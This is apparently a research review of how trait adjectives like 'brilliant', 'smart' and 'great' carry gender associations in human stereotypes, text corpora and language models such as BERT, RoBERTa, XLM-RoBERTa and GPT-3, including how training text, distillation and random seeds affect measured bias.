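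Singapore is a useful place to test the stereotype because girls do better than boys in its main primary school examination and Confucian tradition emphasises effort as the route to success. Even so, the adults' effect size of 0.75 was almost the same as the American figure. The order of the test's two halves made a large difference. Adults who began with men and brilliance on the same key averaged 0.35, compared with 0.15 for those who began with women and brilliance. Both averages were clearly above zero, but the size of the stereotype is less certain than its direction.

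Evidence from other countries is limited. Storage and colleagues' international study included 514 adults from 78 countries, an average of six or seven per country. Participants also had to use an American crowdsourcing site and pass an English test, so they may not have been typical of their countries.

In Japan, the result depended on whether children saw photographs or stick figures. In *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability in Japanese children* (Okanda, Meng and colleagues, 2022), parents told children aged four to seven about a "really, really smart" person of unstated gender, and the children picked that person from a set of pictures. With photographs, girls chose their own sex more often than boys did at every age, by 30 percentage points at six and 16 at seven. With stick figures, seven-year-old boys were more likely than girls to choose their own sex, as the stereotype predicts.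 The researchers suspect that faces, hair and clothing in photographs give children other reasons to choose. Because the children heard a Japanese word, the study is evidence about the stereotype, not about the English adjective "smart".

Where children learn the association is unclear. In Singapore, children whose parents showed it on the implicit test tended to show it more strongly themselves. Okanda and colleagues found no link with parents' attitudes, but they used a questionnaire about gender roles in marriage and family life, which is a much less direct comparison.

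Race can change or even reverse the pattern. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* (Bauer, Poddar and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which American six-year-olds saw White men as more brilliant than White women but Black women as more brilliant than Black men. On the implicit test, however, American adults associated brilliance more with men whether the pictures showed Black or White people. Either the participants' age or the type of test could explain the conflict, since the studies differed in both. In Singapore, the association was about as strong for photographs of Chinese people as for those of White people.

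Most tests of language models use "he" and "she" without mentioning race, so the gender association they measure for "brilliant" could be an average of associations that differ by race.

### "Brilliant" in reviews of professors

The most direct evidence on usage comes from RateMyProfessors.com, where students post anonymous reviews of their teachers. In *The Frequency of “Brilliant” and “Genius” in Teaching Evaluations*, Storage, Horne and colleagues (2016) analyzed 18 fields using an online tool that searches more than 14 million reviews and gives a word's frequency per million words separately for male and female instructors in each field.

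| Word | Rate for men divided by rate for women | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| genius | 3.10 | 1.13 |
| brilliant | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| excellent | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| amazing | 0.91 | −0.09 |

The large gender gaps are in the words about intellect. Students praised men and women about equally with "excellent" and "amazing", so the gap for "brilliant" doesn't come from a generally lower opinion of female professors. In the SPSP article, Storage writes that students used "brilliant" and "genius" more often for men in every field, including those with more women than men.

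These figures are easy to compare with a language model's. Because they are rates, it doesn't matter whether male or female professors have more reviews. The logarithm also equals the difference between two pointwise mutual information scores, so it is on the same scale as a gender lean corrected for the male default. A consistent model that reproduced the reviews perfectly would give "brilliant" a male lean of about 0.59. In Shrestha and colleagues' test, RoBERTa-large scored −0.61 for openness, the group of traits that includes "intelligent", which is a female lean of about the same size.

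"Brilliant" is fairly rare even in these reviews, at about 75 uses per million words. With the ratio of 1.81, that average works out to roughly 97 per million for men and 53 for women.

Comparing men and women within each field was important because fields whose reviews contained more "brilliant" and "genius" also had fewer women among their new PhDs (a correlation of −0.49). In pooled reviews, part of the male lean would have come from students using these words more in subjects with a higher share of male professors. Ordinary text mixes subjects together, so a language model trained on it could learn a stronger male lean than students show within any one subject.

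The word count includes "brilliant lectures" as well as "a brilliant professor". It also includes complaints, such as Storage and colleagues' example "he's a genius, but he can't teach", although "brilliant" and "genius" appeared about a third as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. The website doesn't record the students' gender, so the figures can't show whether men and women use the words differently. Reviews of American professors are also a narrow sample of English, and people may use "brilliant" differently when describing colleagues, athletes or characters in novels.

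### Adjectives for men and women in 3.5 million books

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) used a much wider sample of 3.5 million digitised books, containing about 11 billion words. Software had already analysed the grammar of each sentence, so they could count an adjective only when it described a particular noun. This gave them about 37 million noun-adjective pairs.

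The collection contains 62.7 million male nouns and 30.2 million female ones. Most of the difference comes from one pair, "man" (39.9 million uses) and "woman" (11.5 million). Without that pair, the totals are 22.8 million and 18.7 million. Some uses of "man" presumably refer to humanity in general, so the two-to-one ratio probably exaggerates how much more often the books discuss individual men than women.

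To keep common adjectives from dominating the results, Hoyle and colleagues fitted a statistical model. In simplified form, the probability of adjective *a* with noun *n* and sentiment *s* (positive, negative or neutral) is:

$$P(a \mid n, s) \propto \exp\left(m_a + \eta_{\text{noun}} + \eta_{\text{gender}} + \eta_{\text{number}}\right)$$

The term *m* reflects how common the adjective is overall. The η terms, which differ for each adjective and sentiment, raise the adjective's probability for a particular noun, for male or female nouns, and for singular or plural ones. The gender term shows which adjectives are most distinctive of each sex. If the model left out sentiment and the other noun features, this term would rank adjectives in the same order as pointwise mutual information.

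The most distinctive positive adjectives for women included "pretty", "beautiful", "lovely" and "charming". For men they included "faithful", "responsible", "brave" and "rational". The researchers then grouped by meaning the top 200 adjectives for each gender and sentiment. Those for women were more often about the body and emotions. The researchers found no significant difference in how positive or negative the language was overall, though adjectives for men were more often neutral. The contrast between "rational" men and "beautiful" women matches Amini and colleagues' Spanish results for XLM-RoBERTa.

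"Brilliant", "smart" and "great" aren't among the 25 most distinctive adjectives for either sex in any of the three sentiment groups. They could still lean moderately toward one sex, since a ratio of 1.81 might not be enough to rank alongside words like "chivalrous" and "matronly". The negative adjectives listed for men include "dumb" and "stupid", which fits Boutyline and colleagues' finding that print links men with unintelligence too.

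Hoyle and colleagues also compared their results with ratings of how people stereotype adjectives. The correlation was 0.59 for 63 adjectives that an earlier study had labelled as male or female, but only 0.33 for a larger set of 300 with graded ratings. When they reduced the graded ratings to male or female, the gender associations in books matched people's ratings for 64% of the words. Guessing would match about half if the two labels were equally common. So books reflect gender stereotypes in general, but they don't reliably show how people stereotype any one adjective.

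One reason is reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention what is notable and leave out what they take for granted. The books describe only men as "effeminate", although people rate it as a highly feminine word. "Brilliant" could work similarly. If authors find a woman's brilliance more surprising than a man's, they may mention it more often, and the stereotype that men are brilliant would then make the word lean female in text. The teaching reviews show no sign of this, but other kinds of writing might.

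The collection also mixes genres and periods, and Hoyle and colleagues didn't separate them. "Chivalrous" and "gallant" rank high for men partly because the books include so many kings, knights and princes. Text from a modern website could have quite different patterns.

### Why near-synonyms might differ

"Brilliant", "smart" and "great" overlap as compliments, but the best-supported reason to expect different gender leans is that they praise different things. In the teaching reviews, the male lean was strongest for "genius", weaker for "brilliant" and almost absent for general praise. If "smart" and "great" follow this pattern, "smart" should lean male less than "brilliant" does, and "great" should be close to neutral, like "excellent".

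The reviews can't confirm either prediction. When Storage and colleagues added "smart" to their brilliance words, the link between those words and a field's diversity held, but that test compared fields and gave no male-to-female ratio for "smart". They didn't report results for "great".

Parra's results only partly fit the predictions. XLM-RoBERTa associates "brilliant" more with men than with women, and "smart" is less gendered, as the pattern would suggest. RoBERTa strongly associates "great" with men and "brilliant" with women, which is close to the reverse.

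The other reason is that each word has several meanings. "Smart" can describe clothes, "great" can mean eminent, as in "a great king", and "brilliant" can describe a light or a jewel. When a model fills a gap, the probability it gives a word covers all of that word's meanings, so opposite leans can cancel out. In this invented example, the figures are uses per thousand descriptions:

| Meaning of "smart" | Men | Women |
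|---|---|---|
| Clever | 3 | 2 |
| Well dressed | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

"Smart" looks neutral here because its different meanings are counted together, even though writers call men clever 50% more often than women. Mixed meanings could also give "great" a male lean. Most of the rulers, generals and artists whom older books call great were men, so the use of "great" to mean "eminent" could associate the word with men even if authors praise male and female cooks equally.

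Hoyle and colleagues' lists suggest that meaning matters. "Fair" is one of the most distinctive positive adjectives for women, along with "pretty" and "beautiful", which suggests the old sense of "good-looking". "Just", a synonym of "fair" in the sense of "impartial", is distinctive of men. "Grand" ranks high for both sexes, probably in part because of titles such as "grand duke" and "grand duchess", which don't describe character.

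For "smart" and "great", however, the explanation is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require counting each meaning separately beside "he", "she", "man" and "woman", which none of these studies does. There is also some evidence against the explanation. In a prompt such as "He is a ___ teacher", "great" most naturally means "very good", so the "eminent" meaning could explain RoBERTa's lean only if it influenced the model even where it fits poorly.

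Abstractness is a weaker candidate explanation. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Douglas Guilbeault and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan compared the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models with people's ratings of how concrete each term is, and found that abstract terms tended to be more masculine. One possible reason, based on more than 11 million online images the researchers collected, is that pictures for abstract words are more likely to show people, and the people in online pictures are more often men.

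The link between abstractness and masculinity is unlikely to explain the gender associations of "brilliant", "great" and "smart". The study describes verbs and adverbs, but not adjectives, as more abstract and more male than nouns, which is consistent with the male associations Parra found for "successfully" and "aggressively". For single words of all kinds, the average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was only −0.085, so abstractness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in their gender associations.

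## Why the same word leans differently in different models

Parra found that "brilliant" leaned female in RoBERTa and male in XLM-RoBERTa but didn't test why. The cause could be the text each model learned from, the number of languages in it, the way each model splits words, or chance. Other researchers have tested most of these causes separately, but usually on job titles or general collections of stereotypes rather than trait adjectives.

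### What separates RoBERTa from XLM-RoBERTa

| | RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | About 160 GB of books, Wikipedia, news and other web pages | More than 2,000 GB of filtered web pages |
| Languages | English | 100, including English |
| Vocabulary | About 50,000 word pieces | About 250,000, shared by all the languages |
| Parameters (base version) | 125 million | 270 million |

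The two models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. To separate just three causes (the source of the English text, the number of languages and the vocabulary), a researcher would need eight models, one for each combination, and several training runs of each to allow for chance. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues estimate in *The MultiBERTs* (2021) that one run of BERT-base takes about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips. Five runs of each of eight such models would take about 69,000 hours, and RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa both needed far more computing than BERT.

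Vocabulary is the easiest of the three to assess for "brilliant". In a test like Parra's, each gap holds one word piece, so a model can offer only adjectives that its vocabulary stores whole. If XLM-RoBERTa splits an adjective that RoBERTa stores whole, only RoBERTa can offer it. Both models offered "brilliant", so both must store it whole, and splitting can't explain why they disagree about it.

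Splitting a word could still affect the rest of the sentence. Hossain and colleagues report that RoBERTa and ALBERT break up many job titles, including "engineer", so they left both models out of part of their study. The problem may be smaller than they thought, because RoBERTa has separate vocabulary entries for a word with and without a space before it. A search for "engineer" without the space can miss the entry that the model uses mid-sentence.

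### Training text

Men appear more often than women in the text that masked models learn from, and the models tend to give higher probabilities to sentences with masculine words. In *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022) looked for this preference in eight models, each trained on a different language, such as German, Arabic or Japanese. They compared sentences about men with sentences about women, giving more weight to pairs with similar content. On transcripts of TED talks, the models preferred the male sentence in 51% to 56% of the weighted comparisons, and the preference was statistically significant in every language. On news, it wasn't significant in Japanese, Russian or Indonesian, so whether a model shows a significant preference can depend on the test sentences.

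This kind of imbalance explains a general male default better than it explains why two models differ on one adjective. If men are more common in a text, every word in it has more chances to appear near "he". For the training text to make "brilliant" lean female in one model and male in another, writers would have to use the word differently in the two collections. That is plausible, since about half of RoBERTa's text was news and XLM-RoBERTa's came from the web at large. But none of these studies counted how often "brilliant" describes men and women in either collection.

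### Training on several languages

Parra proposed that multilingual models are less biased because they learn from more diverse text. The best controlled support comes from Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*. They trained six generative models with the same design: one each for English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and one for all five languages. Each model learned from about 52 billion word pieces. On two collections of questions and sentences about stereotypes, the multilingual model was less biased than the others and often more accurate.

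The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on other languages. Only a fifth of the multilingual model's text was in English, or about 10 billion word pieces, compared with 52 billion for the English model. Its lower bias in English could therefore come from training on less English rather than from training on other languages. It also had a vocabulary of 100,352 pieces instead of 32,768, which added about 200 million parameters. Each model was trained only once, so chance could account for some of the difference in bias.

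Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues (2023), in *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, also found the strongest bias in models trained only on English, but they compared ready-made models with different designs. Nie and colleagues cite Levy and colleagues' experiments with BERT models as earlier evidence that using several languages in the first stage of training typically reduces bias. Levy and colleagues did find an increase in bias, but it came mainly from using several languages in the second stage, which Parra's test of XLM-RoBERTa didn't involve.

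Even if multilingual training reduces bias, that wouldn't explain the result for "brilliant". A weaker bias would shrink the word's female lean in RoBERTa, but wouldn't reverse it to a male lean.

### Distillation

BERT and DistilBERT make a cleaner comparison because they have the same vocabulary and learned from the same kind of text. DistilBERT has half as many layers and learned partly by copying BERT's predictions, a process called distillation.

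DistilBERT usually looks less gendered. Hossain and colleagues measured the gap between "he" and "she" in sentences about jobs, and scored DistilBERT at 0.63 and BERT-base at 1.27. In Parra's test, "brilliant" was about even in DistilBERT, though "gifted" and "successful" leaned male.

One reason may be that DistilBERT is worse at using information about gender. *DiFair* (2023) tests models on sentences where the context determines the missing word's gender and on sentences where it doesn't. Distillation cut the scores of BERT and RoBERTa on the first kind of sentence by more than 25%. A model that often misses clear signs of gender will also tend to give similar answers for men and women, so it can look fair without having weaker stereotypes.

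Distillation can reduce gender bias or increase it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that it tended to reduce gender bias in sentiment systems built for one language, but made it significantly worse in systems that learned the task in English and then applied it to German, Spanish or Chinese.

*An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (Leteno, Gourru and colleagues, 2024) looked for the source of the bias inside the two models. The bias was spread across the attention heads, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words, rather than produced by a single layer. It was spread more evenly in DistilBERT. In some cases particular heads stood out, but different heads stood out when the researchers repeated the last stage of training. This suggests that chance affects where a model stores a gender association, and other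 studies have found that chance also affects the association's size.

### How much depends on chance

Training starts with random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Two runs with the same text and settings but different seeds produce models that are about equally accurate but have different parameters. Companies usually release only one of these possible models, and researchers then treat its gender leans as a property of "BERT" or "RoBERTa".

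Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, tested whether that is safe. They put 923 professions into the template "___ is a [profession]" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" at checkpoints from five BERT runs that differed only in their seed and one RoBERTa run. All six runs were other researchers' reproductions rather than the released models.

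Their first finding concerns when training stops. A model's loss is its average error in predicting hidden words, and once it levels off, one might expect the model's gender leans to settle too. Tang and Jiang looked only at checkpoints from the second half of training, when both models had reached that plateau. For each profession they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ratio across checkpoints divided by its average:

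$$\text{CV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the ratio}}{\text{average ratio}}$$

In RoBERTa, the coefficient of variation ranged from 0.21 for the profession whose ratio of "he" to "she" varied least to 0.95 for the one whose ratio varied most. Suppose the average ratio is three to one in favour of "he". With a coefficient of 0.21, the ratio typically varies by about 0.6 in either direction, so checkpoints would still reliably favour "he". With a coefficient of 0.95, it typically varies by almost 3, and some checkpoints could easily favour "she".

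Tang and Jiang tested two possible ways to spot words with unsteady scores. They checked whether scores moved less when the model gave "he" and "she" a high combined probability, or when a profession was common in books. Neither made much difference, so although "great" and "smart" are very common words, their frequency may not make their scores any steadier.

Tang and Jiang's second finding is that the scores vary with the seed. They averaged each profession's score over the late checkpoints of each BERT run and then compared the runs in pairs. The correlations were around 0.60, and all were above 0.40. At a correlation of 0.60, one run's scores account for only 36% of the variation in another's. A released model is a single checkpoint rather than an average, so two released models would probably agree even less.

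### Why the prior was noisy too

Tang and Jiang repeated the analysis with a correction like Kurita and colleagues', dividing each ratio by a prior ratio. The prior came from a single sentence, "___ is a ___", and fluctuated during training like the other ratios. Because it divides all 923 ratios, any change in it shifts the corrected ratios for every profession at once. For example, if a profession's ratio stays at 3 while the prior ratio falls from 4 to 2 between checkpoints, the corrected ratio rises from 0.75, a female lean, to 1.5, a male lean.

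The noise also made some seeds look much less stable than others, but most of that difference disappeared with the uncorrected ratios. Tang and Jiang therefore warn against relying too heavily on a prior from one template.

A noisy prior matters most for claims about where zero lies. At any one checkpoint, correcting for the prior divides every score by the same number, so noise in the prior can't change which words lean more male than others. It can't explain the weak agreement between seeds either, since the correlations were similar with and without the correction. This is another reason to compare "brilliant" with other adjectives in the same model rather than with zero.

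### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam and colleagues trained and released 25 copies of BERT-base, each with a different seed. Tang and Jiang's test used one short template, but Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in a practical task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. They added a small classifier to each copy and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between how strongly the system associates each occupation with women rather than men and the share of women in that occupation in US statistics. A score of 0 means the system's choices are unrelated to the share of women in each occupation.

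Accuracy was nearly the same for all 25 models, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias scores ran from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range comes from the classifiers, which have their own random seeds, so the researchers trained five for each BERT and averaged their scores. The averages were 0.45 ± 0.11. If the choice of BERT made no difference, the spread should have been only ± 0.05. Squaring the two spreads gives variances of 0.0121 and 0.0025, so the classifiers explain only about a fifth of the variation between the averages. The rest comes from differences between BERT models that had the same design and training text.

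One copy stood out, scoring 0.57 with 25 classifiers per model, compared with 0.37 for another copy (p = 0.009). The researchers seem to have chosen this pair after seeing that one of them was unusual, so the p-value slightly overstates the evidence. Still, if the two models had come from different companies, a gap of that size would have looked like evidence that one company's design was more biased.

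Seeds also matter in other settings. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that the seed used in later training affects how strongly models show cognitive biases, and that averaging over seeds gives a more reliable estimate. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) finds that the seed changes the measured gender gap in speech models.

Differences in bias scores between seeds may come from the tests rather than the models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of a generative model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A strong preference for male words appeared suddenly within the first 1% of training, at about the same time as the models learned that "she" goes with "herself". The bias scores varied widely between seeds, and the researchers suspect this was because the tests were small or poorly made.

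The objection may be partly right. Two seeds that score differently do differ on the test sentences, but they might not differ in the same way on other sentences about the same word. Averaging over many templates would probably make Tang and Jiang's seeds agree better. The objection is less convincing for the two BERT copies that scored 0.57 and 0.37, because the significance test allowed for the limited number of occupations. Under either explanation, a study with ten prompts gives an unreliable result for a single word.

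### What this means for one adjective in two models

Tang and Jiang tested professions, as did Sellam and colleagues, so applying their results to trait adjectives is an inference. The gender associations of adjectives could be less stable than those of professions. Shrestha and colleagues' results suggest that BERT-base associates gender more weakly with traits than with jobs, and the same random movement would more easily reverse a weak lean than a strong one.

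Suppose, then, that adjective scores correlate at 0.60 between seeds, as the profession scores did, and that they follow a bell curve in each model. Take an adjective that is one standard deviation to the male side of the average adjective in one model. In a second model that differs only in its seed, the adjective's expected position is 0.6 standard deviations to the male side, with a spread of 0.8 around that. This gives:

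- a 37% chance that it falls within half a standard deviation of the average, where a researcher might call it neutral
- a 23% chance that it falls on the female side

A word can commonly lean male in one copy of a model and neutral in another copy of the same model, so differences in language or training text aren't needed to explain such a result. About 30% of all adjectives would fall on opposite sides of the average in the two copies.

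Chance is less likely to reverse a strong lean. If "brilliant" were two standard deviations to the female side in RoBERTa, it would land on the male side in a second copy by chance only about 7% of the time. Parra does describe the female lean in RoBERTa as strong. But Parra discussed only a few of the adjectives each model produced, presumably the most striking, and among a couple of dozen words a 7% event will probably happen at least once.

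Running the same prompts with "brilliant", "great" and "smart" through all 25 released copies of BERT would show how often each word switches between male and female associations. This would indicate how large a difference between models has to be before it needs explaining, though it wouldn't explain the difference between RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa.

### Changing one thing and measuring again

A stronger way to find a cause is to change one part of the training and see whether the gender leans change with it. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, did this with BERT and ALBERT. One of their measures, called DisCo (short for "discovery of correlations"), works as follows:

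1. Take a template with two slots, such as "[person] studied ___ at college".
2. Fill the first slot with many male and female names, or with gendered nouns such as "the poetess".
3. Record the model's three most probable words for the gap each time.
4. For each of those words, use a chi-squared test to check whether the model offers it significantly more often for one gender. The threshold is stricter than usual because there are so many tests.
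5. Count the words that pass and average the count over the templates.

A DisCo score of 3.4 means that the average template produced 3.4 words with a significant gender association. "Art" and "music" were consistently gendered as subjects of study. Sorting the names and nouns into random groups instead of by gender never produced a score above 0.1. DisCo hides an ordinary word rather than a pronoun, so the male default doesn't affect it directly. But it only counts gendered words and doesn't measure how strongly each one leans.

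This table gives DisCo scores for names and for nouns, along with the kind of bias score that Sellam and colleagues used for pronouns and occupations.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | DisCo, names | DisCo, nouns | Pronoun task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | 12 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| ALBERT large | 18 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| BERT small | 29 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| BERT medium | 42 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
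| BERT base | 110 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| BERT large | 334 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

Shrestha and colleagues' ranking mostly followed model size, but Webster and colleagues found no systematic trend with size. Their noun scores rise with size in BERT but fall in ALBERT. Which model is worst also depends on the measure, since ALBERT-large has the lowest scores on both versions of DisCo but the highest on the pronoun task. Several gaps in the last column are no larger than the 0.11 spread among identical copies of BERT-base.

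#### Dropout

Dropout is a standard training setting, unrelated to gender, that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. Webster and colleagues took the released BERT-large, raised its dropout and trained it for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia. Its DisCo score fell from 3.4 to 0.7 for names and from 1.0 to 0.0 for nouns. On the pronoun task, bias fell from 0.37 to 0.10, but the system also became less accurate, its score falling from 0.93 to 0.88.

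If dropout caused this, two models trained on the same text could have quite different gender associations because of a technical setting. The experiment doesn't fully establish that dropout was the cause, because the model with more dropout also had extra training that the original lacked. The researchers also reported the best of several dropout settings, which exaggerates the effect. The loss of accuracy suggests that part of the improvement came from the model becoming weaker, as may be true of DistilBERT.

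Adding dropout to ALBERT-large, which normally uses none, raised its DisCo score for names from 3.1 to 3.9 but lowered its bias on the pronoun task from 0.50 to 0.21. The same change can therefore strengthen gender associations on one measure and weaken them on another.

#### Gender-swapped text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training text. For each sentence with a gendered word, researchers add a copy with the gender reversed, so "the man who pioneered the church" also appears as "the woman who pioneered the church". If gender associations come from the text, the added copies should weaken them.

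Webster and colleagues trained BERT-large from scratch on text like this. The DisCo score for nouns fell from 1.0 to 0.1, but the score for names, which the swaps had not covered, barely moved, from 3.4 to 3.1. The swaps had covered only nouns and pronouns. This is good evidence that the text matters, because a general change to the model, such as a different seed, would be less likely to affect only the kinds of words the researchers had swapped. In ALBERT-large, however, the score for names rose from 3.1 to 3.7.

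They then swapped names in a version of BERT-large that recognises capital letters. They replaced names beginning with A to M in three different ways and gave the model further training on the original and altered sentences:

| Replacement name | DisCo, names A–M | DisCo, names N–Z |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Same gender | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Opposite gender | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Random gender | 1.2 | 2.0 |

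The random swaps worked best, and they slightly reduced the score even for names the researchers hadn't changed. The same-gender swaps served as a control, since replacing one woman's name with another leaves the connection between gender and the rest of the sentence intact. They still produced about half of the largest improvement (a drop of 1.4, compared with 2.7). Some of the benefit of gender-swapping may therefore come from extra training or from mixing up the names, rather than from balancing the genders.

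These experiments used one training run for each condition. Sellam and colleagues repeated the test with all 25 copies of BERT, giving each one 50,000 more steps of training on gender-swapped text. Bias on the pronoun task fell by an average of 0.162 (p = 0.001), with scores ranging from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. Because the ranges overlap, someone who compared one original copy with one retrained copy could have concluded that the training made bias worse, but the effect is clear across 25 pairs. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that training text causes gender associations, though it concerns pronouns and jobs rather than trait adjectives.

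#### Hossain and colleagues' training on balanced text

The drop that Hossain and colleagues reported for BERT-base, from 1.27 to 0.08, looks even more impressive. Their measure, MALoR (mean absolute log of ratio), combines *N* = 51 sentences with *M* = 60 jobs:

$$\text{MALoR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

Each job's score is the absolute value of the average logarithm of the ratio across its sentences, and the overall score is the average across jobs. An overall score of 1.27 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 2.4 to 1 in favour of one pronoun or the other, and 0.08 to about 1.06 to 1.

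MALoR doesn't correct for the prior. A model that favours "he" by four to one for every job scores 2, and so does one that favours "he" for half the jobs and "she" for the rest, by the same ratio. The fall to 0.08 could therefore come from removing a male default, removing stereotypes about particular jobs, or both.

The training also closely matched the test. Hossain and colleagues collected news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of the same 60 jobs, added a gender-swapped copy of each, and trained the model on this set of fewer than 7,000 sentences 200 times over. The result held across five random seeds, so it wasn't due to chance. It shows that a few thousand sentences can even out the pronouns for the words they contain, but not that other words would change too.

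In their tests of untreated models, ALBERT-base scores 0.62 with "he" and "she", about half BERT-base's score. With "his" and "her", in a different set of sentences, it scores 2.58, the highest of the seven models. A ranking of models by gender bias can depend on which form of the pronoun the researcher hides.

Many of the 51 sentences include a trait adjective such as "great", "good", "successful" or "renowned", as in "___ thought of becoming a great [job]". The study averages its results over all 51 sentences, so it gives no separate result for "great", either before or after the extra training.

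## Trait adjectives in text written by newer models

Generative models write whole passages instead of filling single gaps, so researchers can study their output much as Hoyle and colleagues studied books, by counting the adjectives that describe men and women. A typical study works like this:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as "Write a story about a man who is a genius" and the same request about a woman.
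2. Run each prompt many times, because these models choose words partly at random and produce a different story each time.
3. Find the adjectives that describe each character, using software that analyses grammar, or count words from a prepared list.
4. Compare each word's rate for men with its rate for women.

Researchers who specify gender in the prompt decide how many stories are about men, so a model's male default can't distort the comparison. The default can distort it if the prompt leaves gender open, and the study then also measures how often women appear at all.

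Measuring gender differences in the use of rare words takes a lot of text. Suppose a model uses "brilliant" 75 times per million words, the rate in students' reviews of their professors. In 3,200 stories of 200 words each, the word would appear about 48 times. If 29 of those uses described men and 19 described women, the ratio would be about 1.5, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Counting groups of related words reduces this problem but hides any differences between near-synonyms.

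Companies train most newer models further before release, using example answers and people's ratings of the models' own answers. The adjectives a model uses can reflect this later training as well as the text it first learned from.

### Brilliance in GPT-3's stories

*Brilliance Bias in GPT-3* (Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) is the earliest of these studies to focus on brilliance. The researchers tested the original GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, with four descriptions: "brilliant", "genius", "super smart" and "brainiac". Each model wrote 3,200 stories, 800 per description, half about women and half about men. The researchers asked InstructGPT for a story about a man or a woman. The original GPT-3 could only continue a text, so they gave it openings such as "Chloe is super smart", using ten female and ten male names.

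The researchers removed the prompts and gave each remaining adjective and verb a log-odds score for each gender. A higher score means a stronger association with that gender.

| Word | InstructGPT, men | InstructGPT, women | GPT-3, men | GPT-3, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.167 | −0.905 | – | – |
| successful | 0.312 | −0.818 | 0.541 | −0.839 |
| smart | 0.107 | −1.720 | 0.526 | −0.793 |
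| smarter | 1.335 | −0.873 | 0.312 | −0.484 |
| smartest | −6.216 | −5.976 | – | – |

"Brilliant" and "smart" both lean male in InstructGPT, but "smartest" leans very slightly female. Its scores are strongly negative for both genders, perhaps because the stories often said "the smartest person", which doesn't specify a gender.

The scores are also hard to interpret. A direct comparison of men with women would give one number per word, so the two columns must compare each gender with some larger group. If the scores were plain logarithms, −6.216 would mean that "smartest" was about 500 times less likely for men than for that group. Numbers this large look more like log-odds divided by their standard error, a common way to report this method's results. On that scale, scores between about −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance, and only the scores for "smartest" fall outside that range.

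Every prompt also described the character as brilliant or something similar, so the counts measure how often the model repeated the praise, not which characters it would have called brilliant without that cue.

The wider pattern of words is better evidence. InstructGPT's most distinctive words for men included "created", "invented" and "tinkering", while those for women included "learning", "graduated" and "striving". Both models portrayed men as having more power and control over events, but used more positive words about women. In one pair of examples, the male genius is a talented, somewhat arrogant inventor, while the female genius is very beautiful and has many suitors.

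### Reference letters

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, moved from stories to a task with more obvious consequences. They had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model, write reference letters from short biographies, and compared adjectives using an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}(a) = \frac{n_m(a)\,/\,(N_m - n_m(a))}{n_f(a)\,/\,(N_f - n_f(a))}$$

Here *n* is the number of times adjective *a* appears in letters about men (*m*) or women (*f*), and *N* is the total number of adjectives in those letters. If "brilliant" made up 30 of 10,000 adjectives for men and 20 of 10,000 for women, its odds ratio would be 1.5.

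Both models showed significant gender bias. In a preliminary test without biographies, ChatGPT praised a student named Kelly for her interpersonal skills and called her a "well-liked member" of the community, while it described Joseph as a "natural leader" and "role model". Psychologists call the first kind of language communal (concerned with warmth and cooperation) and the second agentic (concerned with initiative and achievement). Most later studies measure this contrast rather than individual adjectives.

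### Starting from the trait

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, reversed the usual design by putting the trait in the prompt and letting the model choose the characters' gender. Two OpenAI models and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 generated 148,082 short children's stories from prompts that named zero, one, two or six traits. Psychological research associates 12 of the traits, such as assertiveness, with men and 12, such as empathy, with women.

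The gap is the male share of names and other gendered words minus the female share. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means every gendered word was male. The last two columns show how the gap changed when the prompt named one trait.

| Model | Gap with no trait | Change with a female-typed trait | Change with a male-typed trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −0.057 | +0.029 | +0.063 |
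| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.426 | −0.127 | +0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.386 | −0.225 | +0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | −0.129 | +0.055 |
| GPT-4o | 0.432 | −0.206 | +0.097 |

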